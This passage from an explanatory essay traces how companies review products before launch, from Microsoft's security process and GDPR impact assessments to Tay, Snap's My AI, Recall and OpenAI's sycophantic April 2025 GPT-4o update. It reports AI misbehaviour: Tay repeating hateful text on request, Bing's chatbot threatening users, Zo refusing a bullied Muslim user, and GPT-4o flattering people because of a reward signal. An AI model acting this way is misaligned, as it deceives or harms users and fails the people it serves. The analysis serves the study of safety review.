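Microsoft published several comparisons of software from before and after it introduced these methods. The bulletin counts below come from a blog post Howard wrote for Microsoft, the longer Windows Server comparison from a later Microsoft statement, and the Vista figures from Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'* (2008). A bulletin is a notice to customers about one or more vulnerabilities.

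| Products compared | Period | Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days | Critical or important bulletins | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor | First two and a half years | Vulnerabilities | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | Bulletins | 13 | 3 | 77% |
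| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | Bulletins | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | First year | Vulnerabilities | 129 | 66 | 49% |

The size of the measured improvement depends on the measure and the period. The first comparison shows almost twice as much improvement for Windows Server 2003 as the second does. Both can be accurate, because one bulletin may cover several vulnerabilities and people continue to find faults after the first year.

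Counts of reported faults also depend on who is looking for them, so a product can look safer because researchers have moved on to something else. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) draw on their experience of maintaining two vulnerability databases. They describe how one researcher with a simple method caused a spike in reports of one type of fault in August 2008. Databases also count differently, so the same ten faults may appear as one entry or as ten.

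None of Microsoft's comparisons had a control group. The SQL Server and Exchange figures compare the same product at different ages, and people may have found the easier faults first. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, told Computerworld that the number of vulnerabilities matters less than what attackers target and how much trouble the patches cause. He still called Vista a major improvement on XP.

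Howard wrote that the answer to whether the SDL works is "a resounding Yes" and put the reduction in security defects at 50% to 60%. But in their joint paper, he and Lipner called conclusive claims premature. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* mentions fuzz tests by the outside researcher Dan Kaminsky, which also found a significant reduction. These tests are better evidence because running the same test on different programs avoids the problem of uneven attention. All these comparisons point the same way, so the SDL probably made Microsoft's software safer, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

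Microsoft began offering its methods and a threat-modelling tool to other companies in 2008, according to Microsoft's *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008). Its own commitment to security later weakened. In 2023 hackers linked to China read email at the US State and Commerce Departments by forging login credentials with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft should have retired the key, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished the automatic system meant to replace them.

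The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos". The board recommended that the company consider putting new features aside until it had made substantial security improvements. The damaging decision was to stop a maintenance task on a service that was already running, so a review at launch would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. Chatbot makers also make many decisions about running services between launches.

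### Privacy becomes a legal requirement

Ann Cavoukian, later the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed privacy by design in the 1990s. Her principles include making privacy the default setting and building it into a system from the start. Microsoft later added "Privacy by Design" and "Privacy by Default" to the SDL. Companies were free to ignore the idea until the European Union put a version of it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

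Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to protect personal data both when it decides how to use them and while it uses them. The company may take account of cost, available technology and the size of the risk, so there is plenty of room to argue about how much protection is enough. Under a stricter rule, a company may by default process only the data it needs for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. The invented chatbot company would find it hard to justify saving everybody's health details in case they became useful.

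Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Large-scale use of health data is one of the cases listed, so the invented memory feature would probably need an assessment. The company must describe what it plans to do and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and explain how it will reduce those risks. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes, much as a chemical plant must review a modified process.

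If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply and can prohibit the processing. This gives an outside body some power over a launch, unlike security review at Microsoft. But the company writes the assessment, judges how much risk remains, and does not have to publish the result.

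Facebook's dating service shows how the requirement can delay a product. In February 2020 Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it would launch the service across the EU ten days later. The commission complained that it had received no impact assessment with this notice, and its officers inspected Facebook's Dublin office to collect documents. Facebook said it had completed the assessment and shared it when asked, but it postponed the launch and released the service in Europe that October.

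An impact assessment starts with how a chatbot uses data rather than with its conversations. It therefore works well for finding that the chatbot stores too much data, but less well for finding that it flatters people or encourages a dangerous plan.

### Online safety

Some people bullied, groomed or stalked others on social media using features that worked exactly as designed. Neither security nor privacy review fully covered this problem. In 2018 eSafety, the Australian regulator, began working with companies, parents and young people on principles to address it. It published three principles in 2019.

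"Service provider responsibility" means that the burden of staying safe should never fall only on the user. The company should assess what could go wrong before it releases a feature, and make specific people accountable for it. "User empowerment and autonomy" means giving people tools to control their experience, with the strictest privacy and safety settings on by default. "Transparency and accountability" means publishing the rules and reporting on how well they work.

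The principles were voluntary, and eSafety had no power to block a launch on the grounds that a company had ignored them. Australia's binding codes came later. When generative AI spread, eSafety applied the same approach to it. The eSafety Commissioner's *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* included red teaming before release and age-appropriate design.

TSPA based its principles partly on eSafety's and partly on the Canadian work on privacy. It also describes three levels of maturity, which are useful for judging what a company's safety review does in practice.

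At the informal level, nobody is officially responsible for safety. The product manager for the hypothetical memory feature might ask a colleague from the safety team for advice because the two get along, but the next product manager might not. The company mostly fixes problems after they occur, and it doesn't measure whether the fixes work.

At the repeatable level, the company's product specification template includes a safety section, so the product manager has to write something about who could misuse stored memories. Safety staff attend product reviews, and high-risk products must meet a set of minimum requirements. However, the Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that the safety team does not necessarily have a veto at this level. Training is available but optional.

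At the mature level, a risk review is mandatory before launch and leaves a record that an auditor can check. An executive is accountable for safety, and product teams have incentives to choose safer designs. Reviewers of the memory feature would consider particular groups of users, such as gay teenagers who share a tablet with their parents, and the company would keep measuring the results after release.

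The scale describes how a company organises its work, which is easier to observe than whether its users are harmed less. A company can also be at different levels for different kinds of harm. By 2016 Microsoft had required security training, threat models and final reviews for more than a decade, yet it released a chatbot it had to withdraw within a day.

### Tay

Tay was an experimental chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft opened it to the public on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its conversation. A group of users soon began sending it racist and sexist messages, and some discovered that it would repeat whatever they asked it to. Tay posted praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

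Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised two days later. He wrote that his team had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight" about this attack. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* reports that millions of young people there talked to it, often when they were lonely or had lost a job. That success may have made Tay look safer than it was, but users on American Twitter behaved very differently and found new ways to exploit it.

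A threat model might well have revealed the problem. Microsoft needed to protect Tay's public speech, which any stranger with a Twitter account could influence. But security engineers were used to looking for ways to steal data or take control of a computer, and Tay's attackers had only talked to it.

Because Tay learned from the public, it also became somewhat different, within hours of its release, from the version Microsoft had tested. Later chatbots mostly avoided this problem by keeping the model fixed between updates, although a memory feature partly reintroduces it.

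Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, had the opposite fault. It avoided religion and politics too strictly. Quartz reported in 2018 that Zo sympathised when a user mentioned being bullied, but refused to talk when the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. Medical device makers have to check whether a safety measure has created a new hazard, and Zo's filters needed the same check.

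### Google's AI Principles

Google began formal reviews of its AI work after a dispute with its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its AI Principles. The principles set seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and being built and tested for safety. Google also ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that break international law or violate human rights.

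Google set up three groups to apply them. A responsible innovation team assessed each project first, senior experts from across the company advised on harder questions, and a council of senior executives decided the most difficult cases. Google said the groups had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, weighing the scale, severity and likelihood of good and bad outcomes.

Most projects passed, but Google refused some. It announced that it would not yet sell a general-purpose facial recognition service. In 2021 Reuters reported that the company had also turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because of possible racial and gender bias, and had blocked new features for analysing emotions. Google lost business through these decisions, so the reviews were more than a formality.

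Google's executives still controlled the whole arrangement. In March 2019 the company announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after protests over its membership. In February 2025 it removed from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Google continued to review AI, and its *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes separate risk assessments for a model and for the products that use it.

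### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

In 2017 Microsoft created Aether, an advisory committee on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, one of its leaders, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the committee's advice. In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard for internal use. It published the second version in June 2022.

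The standard requires a product team to complete an impact assessment early in development, usually while it is still deciding what the product is for. The team lists the intended uses and, for each one, the people it could affect, including people who never use the product. It then describes the possible benefits and harms and how it will address the harms. The team must revisit the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage. The assessment also covers foreseeable misuse, so it would have suited Tay fairly well.

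Some projects need a further Sensitive Uses review by the Office of Responsible AI. A team must report its project if the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office can then impose conditions, such as limiting who may buy the product, or advise against going ahead. As with the FAA and Boeing, the office depends heavily on the product team to report sensitive uses.

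Microsoft's best-known refusals concern facial recognition. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said that it had rejected a California law enforcement agency's request to use the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. According to The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019), the company expected the system to lead to more innocent women and minorities being held for questioning, because its training pictures showed mostly white men. GeekWire reports that Microsoft also refused to put the technology on public cameras in a foreign city but was willing to supply an American prison. Smith's examples show that the company considered each use separately, but not how much influence its reviewers had.

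In June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a law governing it. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*, reported the decision a day after Amazon's. Bekker (2020) recorded that Smith also promised additional "review factors" for other uses of the technology. Because competitors acted in the same week, it is difficult to attribute Microsoft's decision on police sales to an internal review.

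The link is clearer in June 2022, when Microsoft published the new standard and announced that it would retire tools that claimed to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are and the risk of discrimination. Existing customers kept access for another year. Microsoft also kept some of these functions in an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, where it judged the benefit to be greater.

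### Beyond the reviewers' reach

These reviews covered the products a company built and sold, but not all of its investments. In 2019 Microsoft's venture fund invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, and journalists then reported that Israel was using the company's technology to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. An audit for Microsoft did not substantiate the claim of mass surveillance there. Microsoft still sold its stake in 2020 and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies, saying that a minority shareholder has too little control over how a sensitive technology is used.

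The early AI reviews also reflected the controversies of their time. Most of the uses that reviewers are known to have refused involved police, lenders or governments using AI on other people. The record contains much less about how a chatbot might affect the person talking to it, partly because few people yet had long conversations with one.

Google had to decide whether to release Meena, a chatbot that its researchers presented in 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had repeatedly rejected proposals to open it to outsiders, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the researchers who had pushed for a release, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded their own company. In September 2022 they opened Character.AI, a service outside the authority of Google's reviewers where users talk to chatbots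 that play characters.

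## Releasing early and learning from use, 2022 to 2024

Google's executives kept the chatbot Meena from the public because it did not meet their standards. OpenAI, by contrast, opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback on what went wrong. The company calls this approach iterative deployment, in which a developer tests a system, releases it to a limited group where it can, watches how people use it, fixes the faults and then releases it more widely.

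### The case for gradual release

The argument grew out of OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, a language model it began offering to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Earlier influence campaigns had used long articles written by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot that allowed longer texts then showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

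OpenAI caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 in ways it had not predicted or had thought would be rare. Some used it to advertise dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies. Published safety tests were of limited help because they often didn't reflect the problems staff saw in practice. For example, some tests used multiple-choice questions, even though the model gave customers free text.

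These staff still began with a risk analysis and red teaming, gave the model to a small group, ran pilots for unfamiliar uses, and reviewed incidents afterwards. They ended the waiting list only when they felt more confident that they could detect misuse.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds a second argument, that society needs time to adjust. Teachers who have already used a weak chatbot are better prepared for a strong one, and people who have used AI can say more about how it should develop. The company said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but also wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

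OpenAI made the strongest case for early release in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It reasoned that if AI improves in a series of steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Where the risks outweigh the benefits, however, OpenAI said it might release a model only to trusted users or in a restricted setting.

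The same document presents GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, as an example of the outsized caution the company had since left behind. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and first author on the 2022 account, accused the company of rewriting history, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, a process that looks a lot like iterative deployment. The dispute matters for ordinary features too, because if a company sees its past caution as a mistake, its reviewers will need stronger evidence of danger to delay the next launch.

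Two search products show the approach working fairly well. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group, and in long conversations it declared its love for a journalist and threatened other users. Within days, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions. Google tested AI-written search summaries with volunteers for about a year before showing them to all US users in May 2024 as AI Overviews. Users soon found the feature recommending glue on pizza, and Google restricted its use of jokes and forum posts. In both cases, the faults were obvious on the screen, users enjoyed publicising them, and the first repair was simple. Slower harms, such as a chatbot gradually making a lonely person more isolated, can't be captured in a screenshot in the same way.

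An opinion piece in The Hill compares releasing AI products early to a drug company announcing that the best way to deal with a drug's known safety problems is to let the public start taking it. The comparison is a little unfair because drug companies also learn by giving drugs to people, but volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take part, researchers follow each of them, and an authority can stop the trial. Most people who try a new chatbot feature don't know they are part of a test, and nobody checks on them afterward.

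A company can also release a model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI counts this as support for iterative deployment, and it does support a cautious form in which employees encounter faults before customers do.

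### What a small trial can miss

A feature that seriously harms one user in 100,000 would harm about 1,000 people among 100 million users and 12,000 among 1.2 billion weekly users. Yet a company that tested it on 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no serious harm.

Doctors use a formula called the rule of three for this problem. If none of *n* people in a trial suffers a certain harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who might conclude that their operation is safe because they have not yet had a disastrous complication. The paper gives the rule for groups of more than 30 patients.

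The formula follows from the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true rate is *p*. The highest plausible rate is the one that would produce a trial with no cases only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

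| Users in a trial with no cases | Highest rate still plausible | People harmed at that rate among 100 million | Among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 | 36,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,200 |

These figures are upper limits, and the real number may be zero. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. A reviewer who adds up the limits for twenty different harms will get an alarming total that is of little use as an estimate of the overall risk.

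The table is too optimistic in assuming that the company hears about every case. If it hears about only one in ten, it needs three million users with no reports, instead of 300,000, to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. The rule also assumes that people in the trial resemble later users and use the feature for as long as they do, but a two-week trial can't reveal a harm that takes three months of nightly conversations to develop.

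The same arithmetic supports releasing in stages. A stage with 300,000 users would include three cases of our hypothetical harm on average, and has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the company notices three cases and stops the release, three people have been hurt instead of 1,000. But this depends on someone recognising that three scattered reports describe the same fault.

### Snapchat's My AI

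Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. On 27 February it launched My AI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat+ subscribers. On 19 April it gave My AI to every Snapchat user in the UK.

Snap sometimes uses its subscription to see how its most engaged users receive a new feature. It released My AI, an experimental chatbot, in stages, starting with subscribers, and the first users were unusually young. About 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users in the subscriber stage were between 13 and 17, compared with about 14.5% of all daily Snapchat users in the UK, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

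UK law has the same rule on data protection impact assessments as the EU's GDPR. Snap dated its first assessment Friday, 24 February, and the launch followed on Monday. In the assessment, Snap rated harm to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", and the overall risk as "high". After listing its safeguards, it still rated the remaining risk "high" and marked it "accepted". On paper, that obliged Snap to consult the regulator before launching, but it did not.

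Snap had asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for a meeting in March, with My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the full UK release. When the ICO then asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, describing it as a "live document". The ICO formally demanded it on 19 May, opened an investigation in June, and issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October. A final notice would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an acceptable assessment.

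By then the ICO had seen four versions and had several provisional criticisms. Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations to choose advertisements. The first two versions acknowledged that the risks were worse for teenagers but listed no measures specifically for them. Snap told people not to share sensitive information when they first opened My AI, and the first three versions listed this instruction as a safeguard. Snap later moved the instruction to a support page without recording why, although people were sharing such information. The ICO cited Snap's daily log of problems as evidence that My AI was handling data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

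The log complicates the case for early release because Snap's staff were collecting evidence from real use every day, as iterative deployment requires, but the company did not explore what that evidence meant in its risk assessment.

Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November 2023. It described step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. For each of seven risks, it gave reasons for the likelihood and severity, explained what each safeguard would change, and discussed alternatives Snap had rejected. It also went through the 15 principles of the UK's code for children's online services.

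It also listed measures for teenagers. Snap now treated each user as having the lower of their declared age and the age it inferred from their behaviour, and instructed the model to answer accordingly. The opening notice advised teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and Snap soon let them switch it off.

Snap said the "high" rating had been a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the remaining risk to children had been rated "medium" at meetings just before the launch, and that staff had recorded it wrongly and then copied the error into three more versions. The ICO remarked that such an important error had survived a supposedly rigorous process, but it accepted the explanation. Snap's own choice between "high" and "medium" determined whether anyone outside the company had to look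 at the feature before launch, much as Boeing's own rating of MCAS as "major" determined whether it needed a second sensor.

The case ended on 21 May 2024, and My AI had stayed available throughout. The ICO found that the fifth assessment met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult, so it issued no enforcement notice. It did not rule on whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law, and it declined to endorse some of Snap's conclusions, including the claim that people would be more tentative about sharing information with a chatbot than with a search engine.

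In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), Stephen Almond, the official responsible for the decision, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and mentioned fines. A less charitable reading is that a company can launch with a thin assessment and improve it when the regulator complains. Still, the ICO's request for a proper assessment got teenagers safeguards that were missing from the first versions.

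### Microsoft Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets people search the screenshots later. Microsoft planned to ship a preview on 18 June with a new line of computers called Copilot+ PCs. The screenshots would stay on the user's computer, which removed one obvious danger.

The announcement came at a bad time, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had criticized Microsoft that spring and the company had declared security its top priority on 3 May. Yet according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024), Recall had received little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted the launch to be a surprise.

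Security researchers tried Microsoft's Recall before it reached customers. Willison (2024) summarises what one of them, Kevin Beaumont, found. Recall read the text in each screenshot and stored it all in one database, which gave malicious programs a single, very valuable file to steal. In Beaumont's test, Microsoft's security software detected a common type of data-stealing program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it automatically, and by then the program had taken his Recall data. Beaumont also argued that the feature suited busy managers, who are a tiny share of Windows users.

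On 7 June, Microsoft announced several changes, which it describes in Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Six days later it withdrew Recall from the June launch altogether and said it would first go to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to try unfinished software. In September it published a fuller redesign, in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The two posts together list these main changes:

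- Recall is off unless the user turns it on during setup. Users can also remove it from Windows entirely.
- Users must enrol a face or fingerprint to set it up, and must prove that they are present before searching or changing its settings.
- Windows encrypts the pictures and the search index and unlocks them only after the user has signed in to Recall. A security chip protects the keys.
- Recall handles the pictures in an isolated part of the computer's memory that even an administrator can't open.
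- Access expires after a time, and Recall limits repeated attempts to get in.
- A filter, on by default, tries to avoid saving passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers.

The first change probably protects the most people, because a computer that holds no pictures has none to lose. Kletz would have approved.

In describing the reviews behind the redesign, Microsoft also said that an internal team had spent months examining the design and trying to break in, that an outside company had done the same, and that staff had completed a responsible AI impact assessment. Microsoft gave no dates, so it is unclear how much of this work came before May. Its own standard requires the impact assessment early in development.

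Recall reached Copilot+ PC owners on 25 April 2025, about ten months late. Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) presents the gradual release as a way of gathering feedback, which is true of the period after June 2024. But iterative deployment is meant to catch problems that nobody could have predicted, and the problem with Recall's database was easy to predict. A threat model of the kind Microsoft had long required would have ranked the database as the top risk, and the same security process would probably have left Recall off by default.

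In 2026 Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist who had also criticised the first version of Recall, showed that in the redesigned version a program running under the user's own account could collect Recall's contents once the user had unlocked them. He wrote that "the vault door is titanium" but the wall beside it was drywall. Microsoft told him that his finding was not a vulnerability because Recall was working as documented, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Microsoft has a point, since a program running as the user can often read what the user can read, but few other programs keep a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen.

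GeekWire (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall that April, and that a journalist had said Microsoft was rethinking the feature.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that works with text, pictures and sound, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests of the model. These tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the everyday effects of a chatbot, but they had to fit the same launch date as everything else.

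Three anonymous sources told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. Jan Leike, who had led a long-term safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

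OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the advisory group that reviewed the results to expect little time. OpenAI held back some multimedia features for further safety work and promised to allow more time in future.

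The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including the single week of testing. They differ on whether a week was enough, and outsiders can't settle that. Nobody quoted in the article claimed that the tests had missed something dangerous, and the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass.

To OpenAI's credit, the testing team had agreed a fallback plan in April with senior executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Such a plan is useful for any feature with a fixed launch date, because a reviewer who can offer a tested alternative doesn't have to choose between approving a risky product and cancelling the launch. The plan was less useful for problems that would take more than a week to find. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 exposed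 other weaknesses in OpenAI's launch process. People suing the company have since cited the GPT-4o timetable.

### The commitments on child sexual abuse material

Learning from use is indefensible for some harms because even the first case is unacceptable. In April 2024, ten companies promised to design their generative AI so that it would not produce child sexual abuse material or help people abuse children in other ways. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, organised the commitments under the name Safety by Design.

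According to Thorn (2024), the original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Civitai hosts other people's models, and Metaphysic makes realistic video for film studios.

The commitments cover three stages. The right-hand column below gives the main gaps that Thorn's first annual update identified in October 2025.

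| Stage | What the companies promised | Gaps after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Remove abuse material from training data, test models repeatedly within the law, and make AI-generated images identifiable | General filters for adult content miss some abuse material. Openly released models almost never mark their images in a durable way |
| Deploy | Assess models before releasing or hosting them, block abusive requests, let users report problems, and inform other developers about child safety | Hosting sites do not consistently check models that others upload. Some companies protect their open models less than their closed ones |
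| Maintain | Remove abusive models and services from platforms and search results, report abuse material, and fund research | Search engines still lead people to abusive tools. AI agents and coding tools lack meaningful protection against this kind of misuse |

Cleaning the training data comes closest to removing the hazard, but it isn't enough. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them, so the signatories also agreed to address the risk of training on both together. Thorn found that more companies needed a plan for this. Testing is difficult too, because the law restricts handling child sexual abuse material, even to check a safeguard. Thorn wants formal partnerships between companies and public bodies so that independent testers can work lawfully.

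The smaller companies reported every few months at first, and their reports are more revealing than the annual one. Thorn (2025) lists what each had done and what was still missing. By January 2025 Civitai had detected more than 252,000 prohibited requests since joining, removed 183 models made for producing abuse material, and banned 17,436 accounts. But it still did not assess new models for child safety before hosting them, which Thorn had also noted the previous July. In October 2024 Civitai had reported no new progress, citing other priorities. Metaphysic responded similarly, citing fundraising. It had checked all its training data and let only its employees use its models, which kept its risk low, but it had not yet introduced systematic red teaming.

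Invoke's counts of prohibited requests are hard to interpret because, like counts of Microsoft's security bulletins, they depend on how hard people look for problems. Invoke had detected 73 prohibited requests by October 2024 and 2,822 by January, after replacing an outside monitoring tool with its own. Misuse may have increased, but better detection probably explains much of the rise.

The larger companies reported for the first time in 2025. Thorn said in its update that the companies together blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to create harmful content and removed hundreds of models, and it concluded that safety by design works when companies apply it rigorously. The totals show that the safeguards stop some attempts, but they don't show what share got through. The companies supplied the data, and Thorn did not verify it.

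Companies face no penalty for falling short of the commitments, so Thorn relies on publicity, technical standards and eventual legislation to get companies to meet them. In September 2025, a working group that Thorn had helped set up at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, voted to send a draft standard based on the principles to a ballot. Outside auditors could check companies against a published standard. In the meantime, Thorn has moved all signatories to an annual reporting schedule, though reporting is optional.

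## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a launch review that failed

In late April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. Companies rarely explain how they decided to release an ordinary update, but OpenAI did so in some detail because it had to withdraw this one within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, sets out what the company checked before the release and why it went ahead. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Their account differs from OpenAI's in a few places.

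### The review, step by step

By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers try many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the result. For the April update, they produced many candidate models and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

OpenAI's list of checks begins with offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI uses the scores to estimate how useful people will find the model. The April candidate scored well, including on the tests of behaviour.

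The next step is spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk at length with each candidate and judge whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should act. These checks are meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss, but they produce opinions, which are harder to defend in a meeting than scores.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, such as people seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. The April update harmed people who had asked ordinary questions in good faith, and they were not the main focus of the blocking tests.

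OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of products, and it tested only potential frontier models for catastrophic risks. A change to an existing chatbot's personality would not obviously qualify for either kind of testing, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it red teamed the April update.

The last check was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

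### How the update became sycophantic

After its initial training, a chatbot model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

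The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose someone asks a model whether to put their savings into a doubtful business, and it writes one honest answer and one flattering one.

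| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total if the main signal counts for 90% | Total if it counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the main signal counts for less than 62.5% of the total. The main signal still scores the honest answer higher, so an engineer who examined only that signal would find nothing wrong with it.

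OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment, and the thumbs-up ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Aviation's Changed Product Rule had a similar weakness in accounting for the combined effect of separate changes.

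The thumbs-up signal also made the A/B test less informative. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-ups, so a good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

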